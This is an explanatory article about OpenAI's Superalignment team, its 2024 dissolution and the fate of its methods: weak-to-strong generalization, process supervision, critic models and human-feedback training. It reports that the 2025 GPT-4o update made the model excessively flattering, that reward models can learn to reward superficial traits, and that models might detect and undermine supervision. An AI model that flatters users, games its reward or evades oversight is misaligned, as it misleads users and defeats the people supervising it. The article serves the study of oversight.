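# What happened to OpenAI's safety methods after their advocates left in 2024

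## The Superalignment team and how it ended

The Superalignment team was a research group at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. From July 2023 to May 2024 it worked on how people could keep control of AI systems much smarter than themselves. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had run the company's earlier alignment team. (Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend.) Both resigned in the same week of May 2024. OpenAI then moved the remaining members to other groups, and by the end of the year most of the team's best-known researchers had left the company.

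OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*. In it, Leike and Sutskever wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. They also admitted that they had no way to steer or control such a system. The standard technique of the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback, works only if people can judge what the AI has done.

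### Training a model on human judgement

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of writing to predict what comes next. This makes it fluent but gives it no particular tendency to be helpful or truthful. Developers then train it further using human feedback.

First, raters look at pairs of answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use these picks to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single number, r. The usual assumption is that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

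P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the scores are equal, the formula gives 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these predicted percentages fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

The next step is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers. This lets a limited number of human judgements guide a very long training run. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the language model drifts too far from where it started, because with enough training it will find answers that score highly but that people would dislike.

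Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This lets a supervisor examine more than the final answer, and lets developers reward good steps as well as good results. However, the written reasoning may not match the computation that produced the answer.

The weak point in this process is the rater, because a reward model learns what raters approve of, which matches what is correct only as far as raters can tell. Suppose a model writes two long programs, one of which has a subtle security hole. A rater who cannot find the hole will choose between them for some other reason, perhaps tidier comments, and the reward model learns to reward tidy comments. Reinforcement learning then amplifies the mistake. Hiring more raters does not help if none of them can find the hole.

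This would be the ordinary situation with a system much smarter than any person. Leike and Sutskever concluded that existing alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence. In a footnote, they added that two other assumptions might fail: that a model that behaves well in training will keep doing so in use, and that models cannot detect and undermine the supervision itself.

### The plan of July 2023

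The team planned to automate alignment research by building an AI system roughly as good at it as a human expert, running that system on vast amounts of computing power, and using it to align more capable systems. In AXRP's *24* (2023), a podcast episode with Leike, the interviewer summed up the plan as building a trustworthy human-level AI researcher and then having it solve the rest of the problem. People would only have to directly align a system about as capable as themselves. The danger is that a flaw in the first automated researcher would carry over into everything it aligned, and much of the plan dealt with checking that researcher.

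OpenAI divided the work into three parts. The first was to develop a training method for tasks that people find hard to evaluate. AI systems would help people assess other AI systems, an approach known as scalable oversight, and researchers would study how a model extends what it learns from supervised tasks to tasks nobody can supervise. The second part was validation, which would use automated searches to find bad behaviour and signs of trouble in a model's internal workings. In the third, the team would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its techniques caught them.

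Leike and Sutskever gave themselves four years, until July 2027. OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute (processing capacity, mostly graphics chips) that it had secured by the time of the announcement. To count as a success, a solution had to come with evidence and arguments that would convince machine-learning and safety researchers in general. Leike and Sutskever called the goal incredibly ambitious and said they might fail.

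Parts of the agenda were older than the team. Leike's previous group had already been training models on human feedback, training them to help people evaluate other models' work, and preparing them to do alignment research, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). At least some of the ideas had therefore survived one reorganisation before the one that ended the team, but in the earlier one most of the group moved to Superalignment with them.

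In the announcement, OpenAI also called the team its chief research bet but said it expected many other teams to contribute, both by developing methods and by scaling them up to deployment. It promised to share the results widely and counted the safety of other companies' models as an important part of the work. By that standard, it would be a kind of success if a rival laboratory used a Superalignment method.

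### From the board crisis to the resignations

The trouble began four months later, on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. The board's stated reason was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his post as board chairman and quit within hours.

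Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 800 employees signed a letter demanding the board's resignation and Altman's return, Good Morning America reported. Microsoft, the company's main backer, announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman. Altman returned as chief executive four days after his dismissal. Sutskever, who had already said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal, gave up his board seat.

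It is still debatable how much this was a quarrel about safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for the new board. According to OpenAI's summary, it found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that the decision had not come from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Sutskever later gave a fuller account under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He had spent about a year collecting evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and he thought Altman's conduct unhelpful to any grand goal, including the creation of safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as a person across all kinds of tasks). The two accounts are compatible, because Sutskever could have acted over honesty and also believed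 that honesty at the top affected safety. Neither account includes an objection to the Superalignment team's methods.

The team suffered anyway. Kahn (2024) reported in Fortune, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that Sutskever never came back to work. Other reports said he was still leading the team from a distance, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to its work after late November and no part in directing it. They also said he was the only member with enough political capital to win arguments over compute, and that the team never received anything close to the promised share. The team continued its research without him, and in December 2023 it published its experiments on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one.

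Other safety researchers were leaving by the spring. William Saunders left early in 2024, and Daniel Kokotajlo followed in April, saying he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. OpenAI had also reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a named contributor to the 2023 announcement, for leaking information.

On 14 May 2024, Sutskever announced his departure. He called OpenAI's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was confident that the company would build AGI that was both safe and beneficial. Hetzner (2024) reported the next morning in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues* that Leike had followed within hours with a two-word notice, "I resigned". A colleague, Carroll Wainwright, wrote that nobody at OpenAI had pushed harder than Leike to make AGI safe.

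Leike explained his departure in a series of posts on X on Friday 17 May. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quoted him as saying he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for this research. But he wrote that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities, and that the disagreement had reached breaking point. Fortune (2024) quoted his line, repeated in most later accounts, that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for some months, at times short of compute, and that the research had become harder and harder to do.

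Leike's reasons for leaving concerned priorities and resources, and they are not evidence of why Sutskever left. Leike did not say that anyone had tested the team's methods and found them inadequate.

### The dissolution, and two readings of it

OpenAI confirmed the same day that the team no longer existed as a separate unit. It told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research to meet its safety goals (*OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit*, 2024). The company reassigned the remaining members, about 25 people by Kahn's count. John Schulman, another co-founder, was to take over research on the risks of more powerful models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team*, which cited Wired.

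Accounts differ on the order of events. Kahn reports that OpenAI told the remaining staff about the breakup after Leike had left. Gulf News' *Dismantling comes as such technology faces increased scrutiny from regulators* reports OpenAI's claim that it had begun to dissolve the group weeks earlier. If OpenAI's version is right, the reorganisation was already under way when the leaders resigned and may have been one of their reasons for leaving.

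Altman first responded to Leike by agreeing that the company had a lot more to do and promising to say more. He and Brockman posted a longer reply on 18 May, which Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* printed in full. They pointed to the work of releasing GPT-4 safely and to the Preparedness Framework, the policy OpenAI had adopted in 2023 for assessing severe risks from its models. They expected future systems to act on users' behalf as well as talk to them, and wrote that delaying releases to meet safety requirements would be acceptable. They argued that the company needed "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step" because nobody can imagine every future scenario.

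Kahn took this as a shift of emphasis from theoretical work on making future, more powerful models safe to testing models under development, and Neowin's reporter read it similarly. That is a fair reading of the emphasis, but Altman and Brockman also named scalable oversight, a central part of the Superalignment plan, among the hard problems still to solve, and promised to continue safety research "targeting different timescales". However, they did not mention the automated alignment researcher, the four-year deadline or the pledge of compute in their reply.

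There is a reasonable case for the merger. A separate safety group can produce good papers that the people training the company's main models never use, and researchers who work alongside those people have a better chance of seeing their methods adopted. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reported that OpenAI said it had chosen to bring the researchers into the wider research arm instead of keeping them isolated. The 2023 plan had already relied on other teams to carry methods through to deployment.

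Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that the best explanation for the dissolution was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk from AI seriously, and cited Leike's posts in support. The evidence available in May 2024 does not support so strong a conclusion. Leike ran the team, so his posts are strong evidence of how the company treated it, but they cannot settle what the company would do with the team's ideas afterwards. The word "integration" does not settle this either, since it could describe a method that spreads through an organisation or one that quietly loses its staff and budget.

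The departures of safety staff give the critics some support. By late August 2024 Schulman had also left, three months after taking over. Fortune (2024) listed him with seven other departed safety researchers, including Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu. OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, and in February 2026 the company disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which The Next Web described as Superalignment's successor, after 16 months. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three had accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety.

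Counting teams and resignations is still a poor way to learn what a laboratory does when it trains a model. A method can stay in use after the group that invented it is gone, particularly if it is cheap or makes the product better, and anyone can still use the published papers. A method can also disappear while the company still employs plenty of safety staff. If it uses a great deal of compute every quarter and is useful only if much stronger systems arrive, it probably needs someone inside the company to defend it. A method's advocates are the researchers and executives who developed it or argued for it inside a laboratory, and in 2024 OpenAI lost most of those who had spoken for Superalignment's work. That work included training strong models on weaker models' labels, giving feedback on each step of a model's reasoning, and training models to criticise other models' output. OpenAI had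 also publicly promised compute. The question is whether a method stays in use after its advocates leave.

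## How to judge whether a method outlasted its advocates

A search for recent OpenAI papers isn't enough to tell whether a method stayed in use after its advocates left. A company can drop a technique and still work on the problem it was meant to solve, or leave a promise on its website without keeping it. The answer also depends on how many of a method's authors left, where they went, and what else changed at OpenAI around the same time.

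### The technique, the question and the policy

People often use one name for a technique, the research question behind it, and a company's policy about it. Any of these can last without the others.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on labels produced by weaker models to study how people could supervise models much smarter than themselves. The weak model stood in for the human supervisor. A laboratory could decide that this technique is a dead end and still put a great deal of work into the question of supervision. Burns and colleagues described their methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them, so it would be unfair to call the technique a failure merely because OpenAI did not train its next model that way. It makes more sense to ask whether anyone kept improving the technique and whether anyone used the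 improved versions.

The distinction between technique, question and policy is sharper for process supervision. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) described rewarding a model for each correct step in its reasoning instead of giving a single reward for the right answer. The question behind the technique was how to get reasoning that people can follow and would endorse. A policy might be a rule about whether developers may reward or penalise the written reasoning. If a company came to believe that rewarding the steps teaches a model to write reasoning that merely looks good, it could forbid the technique in order to get reasoning that people can trust, which is what the inventors wanted. Either yes or no would then be a misleading answer to whether "process supervision" survived at that company, because the company would have dropped the technique but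 kept its aim.

The pledge of 20% of compute was a policy from the start, not a technique, so the only question is whether OpenAI kept it.

### Who left and who stayed

OpenAI announced the process supervision results on 31 May 2023, five weeks before it announced the Superalignment team, and named seven authors and seven other contributors. The weak-to-strong paper of December 2023 had twelve authors and was a project of the team's generalization group. The third paper, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), had six authors and came from the team's scalable oversight group. It described CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to point out errors in code.

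Most of the departures happened between April and August 2024. In February, Collin Burns and Pavel Izmailov were still presenting their work as Superalignment researchers in OpenAI's recorded talk *Weak to Strong Generalization* (2024). *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reported John Schulman's exit in early August. Three weeks later, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) listed Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jeffrey Wu and Yuri Burda (Yura Burda in OpenAI's author list) among those who had left.

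| Person | Work they signed | Left OpenAI | Later employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Weak-to-strong, process supervision, CriticGPT | May 2024 | Anthropic |
| Ilya Sutskever | Weak-to-strong, process supervision | May 2024 | Safe Superintelligence, which he co-founded |
| John Schulman | Process supervision (contributor) | August 2024 | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines Lab from February 2025 |
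| Collin Burns | Weak-to-strong | By August 2024 | Anthropic; briefly in line to run a US government AI centre in 2026 |
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | Weak-to-strong | By August 2024 | Anthropic |
| Jeffrey Wu | Weak-to-strong | By August 2024 | Unconfirmed |
| Yura Burda | Process supervision | By August 2024 | Unconfirmed |
| Pavel Izmailov | Weak-to-strong | April 2024, by press reports | Anthropic and New York University |
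| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Weak-to-strong | April 2024, by press reports | An investment firm, which he founded |
| Bowen Baker | Weak-to-strong, process supervision (contributor) | Stayed | At OpenAI in April 2026 |
| Maja Trębacz | CriticGPT | Stayed after the team ended | At OpenAI in June 2024 |

By the end of August 2024, seven of the weak-to-strong generalization paper's twelve authors had left OpenAI, as had three of the seven on the process supervision paper and one of the six on the CriticGPT paper. If methods fade because their authors leave, weak-to-strong generalization should have faded most at OpenAI and critic models least, a prediction that later evidence could contradict.

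Author counts are a crude measure of advocacy. Leike was the only author on the critic models paper who left, but he ran the team. He and Sutskever are the only two authors on the weak-to-strong paper not marked as primary, yet they were the people who could argue for the work with the rest of the company's leadership. Author lists also leave people out. OpenAI's process supervision research built on a 2022 paper by Jonathan Uesato and others that compared feedback on steps with feedback on answers. Uesato, its first author, later worked at OpenAI and is on Goldman's list of people who left, but he is not an author on any of the three papers.

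It is harder to show that someone stayed than that someone left, because people rarely announce that they are still in their jobs. Baker's case is fairly clear, because he is listed last of the twelve authors on *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a post published on OpenAI's alignment blog in April 2026. The post is about monitorability, meaning how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought. The CriticGPT paper listed Trębacz as a current employee in June 2024. Four other weak-to-strong authors (Leo Gao, Yining Chen, Adrien Ecoffet and Manas Joglekar) are not among the leavers Goldman named that August, which is weaker evidence that they stayed.

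### Looking beyond OpenAI

What happened to a method at OpenAI means little without a comparison to other laboratories. Suppose research on it stops at OpenAI. If the research resumes at Anthropic soon after the method's authors arrive there, they probably brought it with them. If it stops everywhere, it's more likely that the method was weak or that something better replaced it. If laboratories that hired none of the authors take it up, the published work was enough for others to continue without them. OpenAI made such adoption easier by releasing its full process supervision dataset and the code for the weak-to-strong experiments.

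Anthropic is the most informative new employer because it hired at least five of the people in the table and has published on their subjects. In 2026, for example, it had AI agents work on weak-to-strong generalization to test whether they could do alignment research on their own.

Safe Superintelligence offers nothing to compare with OpenAI's methods. Sutskever founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy to build one product, a safe superintelligence. 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the company published no research in its first two years, and that for most of that time its website had only a short mission statement and a way to apply for jobs. Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) reported that July that Nvidia had bought a substantial stake in the company, which still had no product. By late August the press expected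 a first model soon, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Two years without published research are consistent with Sutskever having taken all of the Superalignment team's ideas with him, or none of them.

Thinking Machines Lab is more open, but it has no known paper on weak-to-strong generalization, process reward models (models trained to score each step of a solution) or critic models. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded it in February 2025 with Schulman and four others, according to Contrary Research. Schulman had spent only five months at Anthropic, Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*. The company's main early product was Tinker, a service that lets researchers adapt existing models without managing the hardware. Moves like Schulman's are not always final.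 In January 2026 the company lost several researchers, including its co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, and some of them returned to OpenAI, Fortune (2026) reported.

The US Commerce Department picked Burns to direct its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models. While he was in the process of joining, the department chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, instead, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

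For most of these methods, evidence from the advocates' new employers is effectively evidence from Anthropic. This is a serious limitation because Anthropic worked on scalable oversight before any of the advocates arrived, and it might have pursued the same ideas without them.

### Four grades

Each case gets one of four grades, or none if the laboratory has stopped publishing on the method and there is no sign of its use. A method is *studied* if the laboratory publishes research on it, and *used* if the laboratory relies on it to train or check models or code. It is *required* if the laboratory's policy commits it to the method, and *reversed* if the laboratory now has a policy against it. A grade applies to one laboratory at one time, and a technique and the question behind it can have different grades.

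A method that loses its staff can disappear without anyone deciding to drop it. That outcome ranks below "reversed" on the scale, because a company has to think quite hard about a method before it writes a rule against it.

For "studied", the publication date can mislead, because papers come out long after the work. McAleese and colleagues released the CriticGPT paper on 28 June 2024, six weeks after OpenAI confirmed the end of the team. Collecting the data alone had taken them several months, and according to a footnote, Leike did his part while at OpenAI. The paper is therefore evidence of what the team did while it existed. Its release also shows that OpenAI was willing to publish the results after Leike had left, but not that the company went on to fund more such work.

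Much the same thing happened in 2026. OpenAI fired the researcher Tomek Korbak at the start of October, and on 10 November *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and fourteen co-authors, 2026) appeared with his name on it and an almost identical footnote. This study cannot settle whether that line of work will outlast Korbak either, because that would require research that began after the advocate left.

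The evidence for "used" has to come from system cards (documents companies publish about a model's training and testing), product documentation, or staff describing how they work. An experiment on real data is not enough. McAleese and colleagues took almost all their examples from the data OpenAI collects to train ChatGPT, and hired reviewers from the same pool of contractors. This made the experiment realistic, but OpenAI could have run it without making a critic part of ChatGPT's training.

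A method counts as "required" only if there is a written commitment to use it, such as a clause in a safety framework. Even then, the company can usually rewrite the clause.

### What else changed

The biggest change was the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, four months after it dissolved the team. Developers train these models to write a long chain of thought before answering, using reinforcement learning, often on mathematics and programming problems where software can check the result.

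OpenAI's o1 model changed the value of several Superalignment methods at once. Long written reasoning gives a supervisor far more to read, and automatic checking reduces the need for a person or a weaker model to label answers in subjects where it works. If OpenAI treated process supervision differently in 2025 than in 2023, o1 alone might explain the change.

The shift to reasoning models began earlier than the release date suggests. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, writes that in mid-2023 a research project called RLSlow produced the first results that gave its members confidence they could scale up the training of reasoning models. This was around the time that OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, and most of a year before the resignations. The company's technical direction was therefore already shifting while all the advocates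 were still there, and anyone who simply compared OpenAI before and after May 2024 would blame the departures for some of the effects of that shift.

Comparing OpenAI with other laboratories can also partly separate the effect of the departures from that of reasoning models. Google DeepMind, for instance, built reasoning models but did not have these departures. If it changed its approach to a method in the same way and at about the same time as OpenAI, reasoning models are the more likely cause. If only OpenAI changed, the departures become a more plausible explanation, though there could be others.

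A method's alignment tax, meaning the performance, money or time given up to use a safer method, also matters. OpenAI warned in 2023 that any such tax could hinder adoption because of pressure to deploy the most capable model. If a method improves the product, its survival is therefore little evidence of whether advocates matter. If a method with a high alignment tax lasts after its advocates leave, that is much stronger evidence that an institution can keep a safety practice going.

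### A worked example: training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a useful test case because its inventors left OpenAI in more than one wave and it is older than the Superalignment team. The technique was meant to get a system to do what people want when nobody can write the goal as a formula.

Paul Christiano was the first author of the 2017 paper that introduced the modern version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Dario Amodei and Leike were among his co-authors. In 2022 OpenAI applied the technique to language models in a paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. That paper had twenty authors, including Christiano, Leike, Schulman, Wu and Amanda Askell. Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, which Askell also joined. Christiano left in 2021 to start a research nonprofit. Leike, Schulman and Wu left in 2024.

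OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, after the first of these departures. A year later Burns and colleagues called human feedback a core part of training assistants like ChatGPT. In June 2024 McAleese and colleagues drew on a working human-feedback pipeline at OpenAI, with contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT. Both papers mention the technique in passing, without trying to prove that it was still in use, because readers in the field would take that for granted. Such passing mentions are a good sign of how thoroughly a company has absorbed a method.

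Still, both papers date from before Schulman left, so they cannot show that the method outlasted him. Later evidence comes from April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. The company said one probable cause was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI was therefore still using people's judgements to train its models, though in this case with too little care.

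Anthropic and Google DeepMind also trained models with the technique. Even Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of replacing much of the human feedback with feedback from an AI, began with a phase of ordinary human feedback, as Burns and colleagues noted. The technique is therefore graded "used" at all three companies. It isn't graded "required" at OpenAI because no known policy obliges the company to train on human ratings.

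Reasoning models make it harder to judge whether the method lasted. Developers now train on many problems with automatic checks, so human ratings probably guide a smaller share of the training than they did in 2022, but developers still use them alongside other techniques.

Human feedback was an easy method to keep, however. It turned a text predictor into a product that people would pay for, and Schulman and Wu were still there to run it when Christiano and Amodei left. Leike joined them from DeepMind in 2021. The example shows that a method can survive its inventors' departure, but it gives no reason to expect the same of a method that uses compute and helps only with future models.

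### Where the test can mislead

Laboratories do not publish everything they do, so a method can seem abandoned while engineers still use it. The more open a laboratory is, the more a lack of public evidence suggests that it has dropped the method. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company uses a method, and companies disclose 90% of the methods they use. If nothing appears in public, the chance that the company uses it falls to about 9%. If companies disclose only a third of their methods, the chance falls only to 40%. These figures are invented, but the lower disclosure rate is probably closer to how AI companies behave.

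OpenAI's safety research might also have become less visible. The former employee Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish on the risks of AGI, and that the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over publication. He estimated that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety and that about 16 were left. These claims rest on his account alone. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about AI risks was crucial, without confirming or denying what Kokotajlo said about publication. Kokotajlo also said in the interview that some former members of the Superalignment team had moved to groups where they could continue with similar projects. If he was right about both publication and these moves, some of the work continued out of public view.

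The dismissals of October 2026 raised the same worry. Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni wrote that OpenAI's handling of their firing had chilled open disagreement about safety, ABC News reported. Balesni had been working on the company's commitments to keep its models monitorable. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), and it denied that the firings had to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Whichever account is right, employees who saw this have reason to be more careful about what they share.

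A change of name can also hide a method. Someone who searches for "critic model" will miss a bug-finding system called a code reviewer or verifier. The opposite mistake is to count related methods as the same one. Burns and colleagues listed older techniques related to weak-to-strong generalization, including learning from noisy labels and training a student model on a teacher's answers. In most of that earlier work the student was no more capable than the teacher, so counting all of it as weak-to-strong generalization would make the method look far more successful than it was. It is safer to identify a method by which model supervises which, and what the developers reward, than by its name.

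A more basic difficulty is that a method's decline may have caused its advocates to leave. People tend to leave when their work is losing support. Leike's complaints about compute suggest that the team's more compute-intensive work was already in trouble before its advocates left, and that they left as a result.

This explanation does not fit everyone. When Schulman left, he wrote that lack of support for alignment research was not the reason, and that OpenAI's leaders were committed to investing in it. People leaving an employer on good terms often write such things, but he had no need to raise the subject. Aschenbrenner did not choose to leave, if the reports of his dismissal are right. The best way to tell whether the departures caused a method's decline or resulted from it is to check whether the method was losing staff or compute before May 2024. There is testimony about this for the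 compute pledge, but much less for the techniques.

The longer the period, the more other events can affect whether a method lasts. OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff repeatedly since 2024. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that in July 2026 the company put its safety teams and its research under Mia Glaese, with the new title of vice president of research and safety, and that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Glaese had worked on training from human feedback at DeepMind before she joined OpenAI. New arrivals can also become advocates, and a method may last because of them.

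The next month, the Financial Times and OpenAI disagreed over whether the company's Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, still existed. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, and OpenAI denied this. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) sets out both accounts. OpenAI said that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. It did not dispute that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Whether or not that arrangement amounts to a team, outsiders would need to know if OpenAI still runs the same assessments, to the same standard, before it releases a model.

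Evidence from late 2024 may reflect work the advocates had nearly finished before they left, while evidence from 2026 comes after reasoning models, several reorganisations and many new staff. Work that began in 2025 is probably the best compromise.

Finally, there are only four cases, all from one company. If each had an even chance of lasting, three or more would last 31% of the time, so that result would prove very little. The cases are also not independent. Leike co-wrote all three papers, Sutskever co-wrote two of them, and both announced the compute pledge, so a single change in OpenAI's priorities could have affected everything they worked on. Counting the cases that lasted cannot separate these explanations, and most of the useful evidence is in the order of events within each case.

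## Weak-to-strong generalization: the method and its 2023 results

Weak-to-strong generalization lost more of its authors in 2024 than process supervision or critic models did. The method's results from before they left are the baseline for judging whether their departure hurt it. It did well on simple language tests and poorly on the task closest to ChatGPT's training.

### A small model in place of a person

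Nobody in 2023 had a superhuman model to experiment on. According to Burns and colleagues, earlier researchers had either studied the problem of supervising one in theory and with toy examples, or studied people supervising models less capable than themselves. Burns and colleagues instead used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman model. In both cases, the supervisor makes mistakes that the supervised model could avoid.

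In a preview talk a few days before the paper came out, Burns said he had conflicting intuitions about whether the student would avoid the teacher's errors. Training pushes the student to match the teacher's labels, so it might learn to copy the errors too. But a large model has already learned a great deal from its original training text. If it can write complicated code, it has probably also learned something about whether code does what the user asked. The labels would then only have to show the model which task people want done, without teaching it how.

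### The experiment, step by step

Each experiment used one task with known correct answers, and involved fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on a particular task.

1. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, typically for half of the dataset. This was the weak teacher.
2. The teacher labelled examples it had not trained on. For yes-or-no questions its labels were probabilities, such as a 70% chance of "yes".
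3. The researchers fine-tuned a large model on the teacher's labels. This was the student.
4. They fine-tuned another copy of the same large model on correct answers. Its score, the strong ceiling, shows roughly the best that the large model can do.

The models were GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and smaller models that OpenAI had built in the same way. The largest used about ten million times as much training compute as the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" teacher was one of the smaller models, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

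The researchers then worked out how much of the distance between teacher and ceiling the student had covered. They called this the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 74% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has gained 14 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 14/20 = 0.70, or 70%. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling model, which trained on correct answers, scores 1. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, used the same formula in its own experiments.

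PGR is a ratio, so it can make a trivial gain look large. With a teacher at 78% and a ceiling of 80%, a student at 79.4% also has a PGR of 0.70. A one-point error in measuring the student would change the PGR by 0.05 in the earlier example and by 0.50 in this one. The formula also requires correct answers, which nobody would have for tasks beyond human judgement, so researchers can use PGR to compare methods today but could not use it to check whether a method had worked on a superhuman model.

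### What plain fine-tuning achieved

Burns and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the mood of a text, all turned into yes-or-no questions. The second was chess puzzles, where the model had to write out the best move. The third was reward modelling, in which the model predicts which of two answers a human rater preferred, and for this they used OpenAI's data for training ChatGPT's reward models.

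Students beat their teachers in nearly every combination of model sizes, though often not by much.

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Fix that helped most | PGR with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language classification | Over 20% even with very weak teachers; often over 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss | Nearly 80% for the weakest teacher and largest student, up from about 25% |
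| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers; over 40% in some cases where the gap was small | Bootstrapping | Higher, especially for large students |
| Reward modelling | About 10%; almost never over 20% | Generative fine-tuning | Roughly 10 to 20 points higher |

How PGR changes with student size matters more than its level, because the method is meant for students far more capable than their teachers. PGR rose with student size in the language tests but fell in chess. Some chess students trained on labels from very weak teachers did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. PGR does not measure this, because it compares the student only with the teacher and the ceiling.

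The good language results also have a weakness. On many of these tasks, the largest models did about as well with five worked examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning on correct answers, so what they had learned was already fairly easy to draw out. When a listener at the preview talk asked about prompting, Burns agreed that it was competitive for the very largest models but said there were strong reasons to expect it to break down in future.

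In the original paper, Burns and colleagues concluded that plain human feedback "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models" without further work. They changed "will likely" to "may" in the conference version of July 2024. The second wording fits the evidence better because all the experiments used small models in place of people.

### Letting the student disagree

With unlimited data and training time, plain fine-tuning would make the student match its teacher's labels perfectly, and the student's PGR would be zero. The students scored above zero only because their training stopped well short of that. In reward modelling, when the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the end of its first pass through the data.

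The auxiliary confidence loss was the researchers' main answer. A loss is a number that measures how far a model's prediction is from a target, and training adjusts the model to make it smaller. In plain fine-tuning the target is the teacher's label. The confidence loss mixes in the student's own current answer, rounded to a firm yes (1) or no (0):

target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's rounded answer

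The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts. Suppose the correct answer is yes, and the teacher gives it a 30% chance while the student gives it 80%. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student down towards 30%. With α at 0.75, the value for the largest students, the student's 80% is rounded up to 1 and the target becomes 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training barely changes the student's answer. The researchers raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, so the teacher's labels counted most at the start.

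The formula also preserves the student's mistakes. If the correct answer had been no, the student would have stayed wrong even though the teacher was right. The method therefore helps only if the student is usually right when the two disagree, which is probably why it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for small students and far better for large ones. In a talk posted in February 2024, Burns and Izmailov said that the method gave negative results on two or three of the 22 language datasets. On some of the others, a GPT-2-level teacher that was right about 60% of the time produced a GPT-4 student that was right almost 90% of the time.

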